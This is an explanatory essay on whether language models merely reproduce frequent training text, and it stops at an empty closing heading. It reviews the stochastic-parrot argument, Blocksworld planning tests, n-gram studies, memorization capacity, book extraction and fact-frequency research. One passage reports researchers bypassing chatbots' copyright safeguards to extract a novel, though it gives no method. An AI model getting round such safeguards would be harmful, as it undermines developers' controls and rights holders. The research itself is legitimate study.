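# Do language models only repeat what is most frequent in their training data?

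## What the claim says and how a language model produces text

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, that continues a piece of text. Its developers train it on a corpus, a very large collection of text taken mostly from the web, until it is good at predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Because the training consists largely of predicting what people have already written, critics have often concluded that a model can only rehash that text. The stronger, everyday version of this criticism is that a model presents whatever people wrote most often as correct and cannot weigh an argument by its logic.

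The best-known published versions of the claim are worded more carefully, and none includes an outright statement that a model ranks answers by how often they occur in the corpus.

### The claim in its proponents' words

The phrase "stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance) comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell warned of the risks of ever larger models. They describe a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "without any reference to meaning". They argue that a language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contains only the forms, so a model trained on it never learns what the words mean. On this view, readers supply the coherence they find in the output.

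That is a thesis about meaning. The paper does not claim that models copy text wholesale, since a system that stitches short sequences together in new orders will produce many sentences that nobody wrote. It also does not claim that models repeat whichever statement is most common. Its closest claim to that is about social bias. Privileged groups supply more than their share of web text, and Bender and colleagues expect models to reproduce the resulting bias and even amplify it.

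*The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), a New York Times essay by the linguists Chomsky and Roberts and the technology executive Watumull, calls ChatGPT "a lumbering statistical engine for pattern matching" that extrapolates the "most probable answer to a scientific question". This wording is the closest to the everyday criticism, but "most probable" is ambiguous. It could mean the likeliest next words given everything in the prompt, or the answer that most people give, and the essay does not specify which. Its main criticism is instead that such programs describe and predict but cannot explain, because they are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible".

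The essay offers little evidence. Chomsky and colleagues suggest that a model may well misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John will not talk to anyone, by analogy with "John ate an apple" and "John ate", but they report no test of this. They also report a conversation about whether it would be moral to make Mars habitable, in which ChatGPT listed the standard arguments and declined to take a side. But they attribute its reticence on controversial topics to restrictions its programmers imposed, so the conversation is poor evidence of what prediction from a corpus does by itself.

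Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, has developed the claim furthest and tested it experimentally. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, and an n-gram model predicts the last word of such a sequence from the ones before it. He describes what language models do as "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns the record that matches a query exactly, and a search engine returns stored documents that resemble it, but a language model rebuilds a likely completion word by word, and that completion need not match any stored record. As a result, he writes, models "can't even guarantee memorizing complete answers". In his version of the claim, then, models do not normally copy text word for word.

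Kambhampati disputes that language models do "principled reasoning", by which he means a procedure that can establish from first principles that its answer is correct. He grants that models often reach correct answers from memory and pattern finding, and that their guesses are useful when a separate program checks them. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues put the objection most strongly in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024), where they write that models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification".

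His group's central experiment used Blocksworld, a classic puzzle in which a planner rearranges stacks of blocks by picking up, putting down, stacking and unstacking them one at a time. The researchers then disguised the same problems by renaming everything. The actions became "attack", "succumb", "overcome" and "feast", but the rules for when each was allowed stayed the same. Ordinary planning software can still solve the renamed problems easily. *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?* (Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 problems in the original wording and 1 of 600 in the disguised one. If GPT-4 had been working from the stated rules, the names should hardly have mattered.

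GPT-4 dates from 2023, and the same comparison came out differently for o1-preview, an early *reasoning model* (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers). It solved 587 of the original problems and 317 of the disguised ones. Changing the names still made a large difference, but a system that could only match familiar wording should not have solved 317 disguised problems, unless its training data included disguised problems of this kind, which the group had already published.

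### Three claims in one

The everyday criticism runs together three propositions, and each can be true while the others are false.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying claim | A model's output is made of passages and patterns already in its corpus | Long word sequences in the output that also stand in the corpus; failure as soon as a problem departs from familiar wording | Correct output that no passage or template in the corpus supplies |
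| Frequency claim | A model presents as correct whatever its corpus says most often | Wrong answers that win because they are common; answers that change when only the counts change | A correct answer that wins although a wrong one is more common |
| Logic claim | A model cannot judge whether a conclusion follows or which argument is better | Verdicts that depend on how familiar or believable the conclusion is | Verdicts that follow logical form when the content is strange or the conclusion unbelievable |

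A model could write entirely new sentences that all express the majority view. It could also copy a correct proof that occurs once in the corpus instead of a common wrong one, which would be evidence for the copying claim and against the frequency claim.

The copying claim is testable only if "pattern" means something narrower than any regularity, such as a form of words with slots to fill. If any regularity counts as a pattern, then addition is a pattern too, and no output could be evidence against the claim.

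Most everyday questions cannot test the frequency claim, because the most common answer is also the correct one. When a model names Paris as the capital of France, the answer does not show whether the model produced it because it is common or because it is true. Testing the claim requires questions whose most common answer is wrong.

Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, offer a very small one. Give a model the text "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =" and it will answer 12, having picked up from the two examples that the task is to add the numbers and then add one. In the corpus, the commonest sequel to "8 + 3 =" is almost certainly 11. They take this as clear evidence against the stochastic parrot. That is too quick, I would be inclined to object on Bender's behalf, 

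since the 2021 paper speaks of probabilities for how forms combine and never of the single likeliest token, and after two such odd sums 12 may well be the likeliest continuation. What the example does rule out is the crudest version of the frequency claim, on which a model gives the commonest sequel to the last few words whatever came before them. Any serious version has to be about frequency in context.

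### From a sentence to its next word

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The models behind the first ChatGPT had a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. The software draws one token using these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

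Suppose a table of word counts is used to continue the text "Maria had seven pears and ate two, so she had". The last three words, "so she had", occur 100 times in the corpus, and the next word is "to" 40 times, "no" 25 times and "five" 3 times (these counts are invented). The table therefore gives "to" a probability of 40 per cent and "five" 3 per cent, since it uses only those three words and not the earlier ones about the pears. A longer context would include the pears, but the full ten words never occur in the corpus, so the table has no counts from which to calculate a probability.

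Counting word sequences becomes impractical as contexts get longer. In his tutorial *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning* (2024), Kambhampati calculates that a table of counts for 3,000-word contexts, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would need 50,000 to the power of 3,000 rows. That number has more than 14,000 digits, and nearly every entry in the table would be zero. A network with about 175 billion adjustable numbers cannot hold such a table. It approximates the table with a much smaller function, which has fewer zeros because it treats similar sequences alike. Kambhampati calls this generalization.

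A trained network might continue the sentence about Maria by giving "five" a probability of 60 per cent, "only" 30 per cent and "to" 10 per cent. It might favour "five" because the corpus has many sentences about people who had seven apples or seven coins and parted with two, or because part of the network subtracts. The output is the same either way. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a different sentence, such as one in which Maria has 4,318 pears and sells 1,749.

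The label "n-gram model" specifies a model's input (the preceding tokens) and output (a probability for the next one), but not how the model gets from one to the other. A program that calculated every sum exactly would fit the description as well as a table of counts does, so researchers have had to measure how closely real networks follow simple counts.

The draw also affects what users see, and two settings usually control it. Temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities. The software raises each one to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them to add up to one. Top-p then keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set level and discards the rest. *When2Think* (2026), a study of how much models should reason, used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 for ordinary models, and 0.6 and 0.95 for reasoning models. At the settings for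 ordinary models, Maria's "five" rises from 60 to about 73 per cent, "only" falls to 27, and "to" drops out. With these settings, even a network that matched the corpus perfectly would produce the most common continuation more often than it appears in the corpus.

### What the training rewards

*Pretraining*, the first stage of training, adjusts the network to lower a score called the loss. For each token in the corpus, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigned to that token given the preceding text. If the next word is "five", the loss is 3.51 if the network gave "five" a probability of 3 per cent, and 0.51 if it gave it 60 per cent.

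The frequency claim has a real basis in how models are trained. If the corpus contains a question 100 times in identical words, followed 70 times by a wrong answer and 30 times by the right one, the loss on those passages is lowest when the model gives the wrong answer a probability of 70 per cent and the right one 30 per cent. This is *frequency matching*, in which each answer's probability equals its share of the answers in the training data, and nothing in the loss favours the true answer over the false one.

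The calculation applies only to contexts that recur, though, and most long contexts occur once or never. For a new context, the probabilities depend on which regularities the network learned from other text. If a corpus contains arithmetic with many different numbers, the network can predict it more efficiently by learning a method for arithmetic than by memorizing each answer. But it has to memorize the capital of France, because no calculation produces it.

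Training may not find a computation even where one would help. Kambhampati gives the example of random logic puzzles in which the task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables can satisfy a list of conditions. A network trained on a huge number of these could learn the procedure that solves them. He thinks it is more likely to learn that puzzles with many conditions per variable usually have no solution, which would let it predict well without solving anything. An observer can't tell from the loss which of the two a network has learned.

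There is some direct evidence that language models use both recall and step-by-step reasoning to reach an answer. *Reasoning or Retrieval?* (2025) tested reasoning models by inserting a misleading cue into their reasoning and by planting a false answer in their memory. Either change could alter the final answer. The effect was larger when both pointed to the same wrong answer. When they pointed to different wrong answers, the outcome varied with the model and the subject. These results fit a process in which recall and reasoning both contribute, but planting errors cannot show how much each contributes when nobody interferes.

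Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues text. The models people talk to have also gone through *post-training*, whose stages reward different things. Fine-tuning on written examples still rewards predicting the next token, but the text is now a chosen set of good answers. In training on human ratings, people compare answers and the model shifts towards the kind they prefer, which favours correct answers only as far as the raters can recognise them. Only training on checked answers rewards correctness directly.

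Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 models in early 2025. The model wrote several attempts at each of a set of questions whose answers a program could verify. The program scored only the final answer, and training then made the successful attempts more probable. This procedure doesn't reward an answer for being common. If a base model gives a common wrong answer in 60 per cent of its attempts and the right one in 3 per cent, then 64 attempts will include at least one right answer about 86 per cent of the time, and only the right answers are rewarded. The method works only if the model sometimes produces the right answer and something can check it. Answers are far easier to check in mathematics and programming than in history or ethics.

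The text that such a model writes before its answer is its *chain of thought*. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the technique began in 2022 as a way of prompting. Models did better on simple logic and mathematics problems when the prompt showed worked examples or just asked them to think step by step. In 2024, OpenAI's o1 became the first model trained to do this without being asked. The technique works through ordinary next-token prediction. Every token the model writes becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next, so once it has written "7 − 2 = 5", "five" is a much more likely answer. Researchers disagree about whether the written steps amount to reasoning, and Kambhampati's group objects even to the name in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2026).

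Kambhampati's position has shifted as the models have changed. In 2025 he and his colleagues described post-training as "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". In their account, a checker separates good attempts from bad and training stores the result, so the model later produces directly what once took trial and error. They wrote that "the jury is still out" on whether reasoning models had moved beyond approximate retrieval. In July 2026 he told Quanta Magazine that the models sit "somewhere in the middle" between pattern matching and reasoning, closer to pattern matching, and that most of the time they probably do not learn the underlying algorithm.

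This account gives the frequency claim very little support. If a checker decides which attempts the model learns from, the model learns to retrieve easily what passed the check, however rare it was in the corpus. The account is much more relevant to the logic claim. It predicts that a model with stored results of reasoning but no general method will do well on problems up to about the length and difficulty its training covered, and begin to fail beyond that.

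## How closely output follows word counts and copies training text

Kambhampati likens language models to n-gram models. Researchers can measure how similar the two are by counting words in a corpus and checking how well the counts predict the probabilities that a model assigns. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, did this for 1,418 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive points in training. Their result is the strongest evidence for the copying claim, though the evidence is weaker later in training.

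### Predicting a model's output from three numbers

The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and came in three designs. Each was trained on one of two public corpora, The Pile or OpenWebText. Outsiders cannot run the test on ChatGPT or Claude because it requires access to the training corpus, which the developers of those models do not publish.

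The researchers collected more than 110,000 words, each in a web sentence that neither corpus contains, and computed three numbers for every word. For "five" in the sentence about Maria and her pears, the first number is how common "five" is in the whole corpus. The second is its 5-gram probability, which is how often "five" follows "two, so she had". If the corpus lacks that five-word sequence, the calculation drops the earliest word and repeats. The counts come from a search tool, introduced in *Infini-gram* (2024), that can count sequences of any length in a trillion-token corpus.

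The third number measures how similar "five" is in meaning to the words before it. A separate program represents each word as a list of numbers, and words used in similar contexts have similar lists. The researchers compared the list for "five" with the average of the lists for the words before it.

They then fitted a linear regression, a weighted sum of the three:

log(model's probability) ≈ a + b₁ × log(word frequency) + b₂ × log(5-gram probability) + b₃ × similarity

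For each checkpoint, the researchers chose the values of a, b₁, b₂ and b₃ that brought the sum as close as possible to the model's log-probabilities. R² is the share of the variation in log-probability between words that the sum reproduces. If R² is 1, the three numbers determine the model's probability for every word, and if it is 0, they don't help predict it.

R² peaks at between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model, which is where the paper's figure of "up to 98%" comes from. The peak comes early in training, when word frequency has its strongest effect on the output. After that, the weight on word frequency drops, the weight on the 5-gram probability rises, and the overall fit gets sharply worse before it levels off. R² falls furthest in the largest models, but stays above 0.5 even there.

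That last figure gives the copying claim some support, since three crude numbers still account for more than half of the variation in the output of a 12-billion-parameter model at the end of its training. Michaelov and colleagues also stopped at sequences of five words, so longer ones might account for more. They found, too, that models continue to give common words more probability than the 5-gram counts warrant. This is a real bias towards frequent words, which is different from a bias towards frequent opinions.

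Any good predictor of English will largely agree with the word counts, because the counts record what people write. So none of this shows that the models work by counting. Michaelov and colleagues borrowed their regression from studies of how people anticipate words, where a correlation with word counts does not mean that readers store a table of counts.

Using counts from the wrong corpus (The Pile for models trained on OpenWebText, and the reverse) hardly changed the regression's fit. Short sequences have similar frequencies in any large sample of English, so this is what one would expect if the regression mostly captures facts about English and very little about the particular texts a model was trained on.

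Counting plays some part in how language models predict words. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work that found single neurons devoted to particular word sequences and small circuits that predict a word from the one before it. But by the point in training when counts match the largest models' predictions least well, those models already outperform smaller ones on standard tests. The researchers suggest that a model may have to go through a stage of predicting words from n-gram (short word sequence) counts before it learns more abstract patterns.

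An older study, Nguyen's *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (2024), used a more flexible set of rules. Nguyen trained a small model on TinyStories, a corpus of simple children's stories written by GPT-4, and a larger model on Wikipedia. The rules look at up to seven preceding tokens and keep each one, ignore it, or treat it as a blank that any token can fill. After "the tired dog", one rule counts what follows exactly those words, and another counts what follows "the", then any word, then "dog". Rules like the second let Nguyen test for simple templates as well as exact wording.

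"Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics" compared language models' predictions with several hundred rules that predict the next token from counts of short token sequences in the training data. For each prediction, it selected the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's. That rule's most likely next token matched the model's in 79 per cent of cases on TinyStories and 68 per cent on Wikipedia.

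These figures are less impressive than they seem, because Nguyen chose the rule after seeing the model's answer, and with hundreds of rules, one will often agree. He also tried a rule fixed in advance, which always used the longest run of preceding tokens, up to seven, that occurs in the corpus. It agreed with the model 56.7 per cent of the time on TinyStories. Nguyen says his rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, because they don't specify which rule will fit which sentence. He also thought it clear in 2024 that the leading models went well beyond such rules, for instance when asked for a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics.

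### Most long sequences have no count to reproduce

Even a context much shorter than the 3,000 words in Kambhampati's example will usually have no count, because it never appeared in the training data. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁵, or about 3 × 10²³, five-token sequences. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens can contain at most 15 trillion of them, fewer than one in 20 billion. This ratio exaggerates the problem, because most of the possible sequences are gibberish that nobody would write.

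But sensible text also contains sequences that are rare or missing in the corpus. When Nguyen let his fixed rule use three preceding tokens instead of two, its agreement with the model rose from 42.5 to 48.7 per cent. Going from six tokens to seven raised it only from 55.9 to 56.7 per cent. This must be at least partly because longer sequences are less likely to occur in the corpus, so the rule falls back on shorter ones more often.

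A context that occurs only once is little more useful for predicting the next word than one that never occurs, because its count gives a probability of 100 per cent to the one word that happened to follow. Nguyen checked about six thousand seven-token contexts from the TinyStories corpus and found that the more often a context occurred, the closer the model's probabilities came to the counts. For all but the most frequent contexts, the agreement ranged from nearly perfect to almost none.

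This would be expected if the model matches frequencies only in contexts that recur many times. In other cases, it has to rely on contexts that resemble the current one. The argument about copying is over whether they resemble it in wording or in structure, which cannot be determined from counts.

### How much of its corpus a model can store

A model could also copy without counting anything, by storing its training text and looking up the nearest passage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit on how much a model can store.

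Researchers trained small models on sequences of random tokens. Random data contains no regularities, so a model can get better at predicting it only by memorizing it. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so recording one takes 11 bits (2,048 is 2 to the power of 11), and recording a sequence of 64 takes 704 bits. If the trained model gives each correct token a probability of one half, someone with access to the model needs only 1 bit per token, or 64 bits in all, to record the sequence, so the model must be storing the other 640 bits.

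The researchers added this up over data sets of increasing size. The total rose to a limit proportional to the model's size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Estimates for individual models with 16-bit parameters ranged from 2.9 to 3.9. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits went unused.

Meta's smaller Llama 3 model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. That is one bit, enough to answer one yes-or-no question, for every 520 tokens, or about a page of text. At four characters per token, the training text takes up about 60 terabytes, so the model could store the equivalent of 0.006 per cent of it.

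The calculation extrapolates a long way, since Morris and colleagues measured capacity on models of at most 20 million parameters, at least 400 times smaller than the eight-billion-parameter model. The number of bits stored per parameter also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, from experiments with made-up facts, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 from repeating the random-data test with a different family of models. Either figure would make the share even smaller. Whatever the measured capacity, eight billion parameters of 16 bits each take up 16 gigabytes, so even a model that used every bit for storage could hold less than 0.03 per cent of the raw text.

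Even if compression could shrink the corpus to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only 0.06 per cent of it at the measured capacity. Much better compression might let it hold more, but compression works by using regularities in the text, and a model that reconstructs most of its corpus from regularities has learned something more general than the passages.

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text, after removing all duplicates. Their models memorized individual passages until they reached their capacity. As the data grew beyond that point, the models memorized less of each passage and got better at predicting text they had not seen. With enough data, they completed passages from the training data word for word no more often than passages from outside it. The researchers conclude that in this setting every successful completion came from general knowledge of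 the language.

Real corpora contain many duplicates, though, and a limit on how much a model can store in total does not determine which texts it stores. The first Harry Potter novel is about 77,000 words, or roughly 450,000 characters. A 3.6-gigabyte store containing nothing else could hold 8,000 books of that length without compression.

### Books that models have memorized

To show that a model has memorized a passage, a researcher has to rule out coincidence. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives the usual minimum as 50 matching tokens, or about 37 words. The chance of an accidental match falls very quickly with length because each extra word multiplies the number of possible continuations. Even a model that gave each correct token a 90 per cent probability would get 50 in a row right only about one time in 200.

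*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied this standard to 200 books and 14 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 titles that several of the models had trained on. For overlapping passages throughout each book, the researchers calculated the probability that a model would reproduce the next 50 tokens exactly, and they counted a passage as memorized if that probability was at least 0.1 per cent.

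Most of the models had memorized very little of most of the books. The main exception was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. It could produce a near-perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter novel from the opening words. The table compares that novel with *Sandman Slim*, a less famous one whose author was suing Meta. It shows what share of each book lies in passages that a model would reproduce exactly with a probability of at least 1 per cent or at least 50 per cent.

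| Model | Harry Potter, at least 1% | Harry Potter, at least 50% | Sandman Slim, at least 1% | Sandman Slim, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

All three models had trained on both books. Averages don't show this kind of difference. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6 per cent of a random sample of passages from Books3.

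The researchers checked their method on books that the models could not have been trained on. In a novel published in 2025, after Llama 3.1 was trained, only the copyright notice and some popular quotations met the standard. Of the roughly 62,000 other passages, the most likely had a probability of about one in 10 quadrillion. The researchers also tested Phi 4, a Microsoft model that was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book from Books3. It reproduced only a few famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and from a speech by Barack Obama.

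Those quotations appear all over the web. Repetition is also the most likely reason that a model memorizes a very popular novel but not an obscure one, although Cooper and colleagues say the causes are not fully understood. So frequency probably has a strong influence on which wording a model can reproduce. The frequency claim, however, is about what a model presents as correct.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tested four of them in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Counting only long, nearly exact matches, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the same Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok produced the text when asked directly. Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after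 the researchers bypassed their safeguards, and GPT-4.1 still stopped at the end of the first chapter.

These figures show that the text is in the models, but not how often a user would come across it. The researchers mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorized, and they used different settings for each model, so the percentages don't rank the models. Most experiments on the eleven copyrighted books they tried recovered 10 per cent or less. Newer models have since replaced all four models tested.

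*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, another paper from 2026, reports a higher figure, with commercial models reproducing up to 85 to 90 per cent of a book after some extra training. Cooper, who worked on both of the studies above, argues that the measurement is invalid. It counts any match of five or more words, even a phrase like "two cups on the table", and pools the matches from a hundred attempts at each excerpt. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, so a model could have assembled some of the matches from words in the prompt.

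By this measure, 24 of the 243 book and model combinations scored between 20 and 51 per cent, even though no single attempt had matched more than 20 consecutive words of its target excerpt. Cooper does not dispute the paper's longest matches, one of which is about 460 words long. Nobody has run the procedure on books outside the models' training data, so the size of the error is unknown. Until somebody does, the figure of 85 to 90 per cent should not count as evidence for the copying claim.

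### How much of ordinary output is copied

Aerni, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models*, studied everyday requests rather than requests to recite a book, which few people make. They gave 3,696 prompts, for things like travel posts, tutorials, essays and short stories, to the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini models of that year. They then searched for the output in 10 terabytes of web text, a substitute for the models' unpublished training data, and measured how much of the output consisted of strings of at least 50 characters that appear word for word in that text.

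The share was between 7 and 15 per cent, depending on the model. Fifty characters is about the length of "Please do not hesitate to contact me if you have any", and the researchers found that matches of this length included stock phrases as well as rarer text. Longer matches were far less common. About 2.5 per cent of the texts contained a match of 100 characters, and about 0.01 per cent contained one of 1,000. In the worst cases, nearly the whole answer consisted of snippets found online, often from several sources.

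The critics are right that models rely more on existing wording than people do. When people wrote on the same kinds of task, the median text contained no 50-character match, whereas the median for models was as high as 7.5 per cent. The one exception was film reviews, where the human average rose above 7 per cent because some reviewers had plagiarized.

The amount of model output that overlaps with web text depends on the task. Explanatory writing produced three to ten times as much overlap as creative writing, and requests for encyclopedia entries produced the most, at over 27 per cent. Some of the overlap comes from memory of particular texts, not just stock phrasing, since news articles about events before a model's training cutoff had almost twice the overlap of articles about later events. The web collection used for comparison ended in March 2022 and covered only public pages, so all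 these figures are lower bounds.

Merrill and Elazar (2024), in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, could search the models' actual training data because they used the openly documented Pythia models. Sequences of five or more words were new less often in the models' text than in human text, but shorter sequences were new more often. Novelty was lower for larger models and for settings that restrict sampling to likely tokens. Aerni and colleagues found that temperature made almost no difference to the copying they measured in chatbots, so the effect of sampling settings may not carry over to the products people use.

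Those models are all from 2024 or earlier. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in language technology research, includes a small test of newer ones. GPT models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, wrote whole research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Some of the real papers were from 2019 and were probably in the training data. Apart from wording already in the abstracts, the generated papers shared almost no 13-word sequences with the originals, and the longest shared runs were entries in standard reference lists.

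The test compared each generated paper with its own source and one unrelated paper, so it could not detect phrases taken from anywhere else. A search for exact matches also misses paraphrases, as well as templates that are longer and looser than those in Nguyen's rules. For example, a generated paper could share no 13-word sequence with any earlier paper and still follow the same outline as hundreds of them.

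## Common facts, rare facts and popular errors

The claim that language models only repeat what is most frequent in their training data is strongest for recall of facts. Repetition helps models memorize both facts and famous novels. The more training documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, the more likely a model is to get it right.

The claim is that language models give a common answer over a rarer one. Most of the research has counted only the documents that support the correct answer, not those that support a wrong one, which limits how much the results can prove.

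### Counting the documents behind a fact

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many training documents were relevant to each question in two large sets of quiz questions. They used a program to label the people, places and things in every document in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence.

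This count is rough, because a document can mention both without saying where Dante was born. The researchers read a sample of 300 documents and found that 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when its corpus had around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when it had around 10,000. Counts of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, predicted accuracy much less well, and did not predict it at all among questions whose two terms rarely appeared together.

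Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about obscure things are just harder by looking at how well people answered them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, but they had the relevant Wikipedia page in front of them, so their results show only that these questions are easy to answer from a text.

A retraining experiment is better evidence, because it shows that the relevant documents themselves affect accuracy. The researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then picked 100 questions from each frequency band, deleted every relevant document (about 30 per cent of the corpus) and trained the model again. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had lost many documents. It hardly changed on questions that had only had a few, because the original model had already got most of those wrong.

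This supports a claim about memory more than a claim about majorities. Suppose ten documents give an obscure poet's birthplace and none gives a different one. A model that repeated whatever its corpus says most often would answer correctly, because the correct answer has no competition. BLOOM usually failed on questions with so little support, which suggests that it had never stored the answer. (Why a model then invents something instead of admitting ignorance is a separate question.)

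Many facts about famous people are themselves obscure, so a person's fame doesn't guarantee that a model can answer questions about them. *Head-to-Tail* (2023) sorted its questions by the popularity of the person or thing they were about. As expected, GPT-4 was less accurate on obscure subjects, but even on popular ones it answered only 48 per cent of the general-knowledge questions correctly.

These models are old. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM and estimated that a model would need more than a quintillion (10¹⁸) parameters to match people on questions about rare facts. Their estimate extrapolates from one family of models over several orders of magnitude, and it doesn't account for changes in training. The largest models of the time were trained on hundreds of billions of tokens, while Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion.

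A much cheaper remedy is to put the relevant text in the prompt. When the researchers did this with Wikipedia paragraphs, accuracy rose steeply, and the models now did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people had. A chatbot that searches the web before it answers can therefore get a rare fact right without having memorized it.

### Following facts through training

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) followed 1,197 facts through the training of OLMo-7B, whose developers publish its corpus and checkpoints. The researchers asked the model for each fact in 12 languages and counted the training documents in which the fact's two terms appear together.

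By the end of training, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. It had already reached 0.95 after about 125 billion tokens. In English, the model recalled about 80 per cent of the facts after 209 billion tokens and improved very little over the next 1.5 trillion.

The correlation of 0.93 describes how the share of facts recalled changes with frequency. Whether the model will recall an individual fact is harder to predict from frequency. Liu and colleagues also tried a simple rule for each language, which predicts that the model will recall a fact if it appears in at least a certain number of documents. They chose the number that made the rule right most often.

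| Language | Documents needed | Predictions that were right | Facts recalled despite falling below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 108 | 82% | 7 |
| Spanish | 12 | 60% | 169 |
| Russian | 370 | 72% | 330 |
| Arabic | 3,485 | 83% | 209 |

The English result is weaker than it looks. The model recalls about 80 per cent of the English facts, so a rule that always predicted recall would be right nearly as often as one based on frequency.

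In Arabic, nearly all the rule's mistakes were facts below the threshold that the model still recalled. Liu and colleagues attribute most such cases to transfer from English, in which the model learns a fact from English documents and can use it in another language where the corpus rarely mentions it. In support of this, they found that the model represented these questions more like their English versions than it did questions about rare facts it got wrong.

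Transfer was most common for names and for relations with few possible answers, such as which continent a country is on, where a guess also has a fair chance of being right. It is still a problem for any version of the frequency claim based on how often a wording appears, because the model produced the Arabic wording even though it was rare.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked at what repetition changes inside the network. A network represents "France" as a long list of numbers, and after several layers of calculation it arrives at another list, from which it produces "Paris". For some relations, one short formula approximates all those layers:

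o ≈ W × s + b

Here s is the list for the country, o is the list that yields the capital, W is a table of numbers, and b is another list of numbers. The same W and b have to work for France, Japan and every other country. The researchers estimated W and b for each relation from eight examples of it.

The researchers tested each formula by using it to edit the network. For example, if the model said that Miles Davis played the trumpet, they used the formula to change the model's list of numbers for him to fit a guitarist, then checked whether the answer became "guitar". They counted a relation as nearly perfectly regular when such edits worked more than 90 per cent of the time.

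In OLMo-7B, relations reached that level once their pairs of terms had appeared together about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J (a 6-billion-parameter model) and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It made little difference when in training a model reached the threshold. In the OLMo models, the success of the edits correlated more strongly with co-occurrence (0.82) than with the frequency of the subject alone (0.66) or the object alone (0.59).

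Repetition therefore seems to do more than strengthen a stored sentence. When a relation comes up often, such as the one between countries and their capitals, the network learns a common formula that it can apply to all the relation's members. This is very different from keeping a table of phrases and their counts, although the formula does not itself contain the fact that Paris is the capital of France. That information still has to be in the numbers that represent France.

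A model can also recall facts well below these thresholds. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, although a star and its constellation appeared together only about 21 times on average. The formula worked poorly for this relation, and edits succeeded 44 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls these facts.

### Where counts predict little

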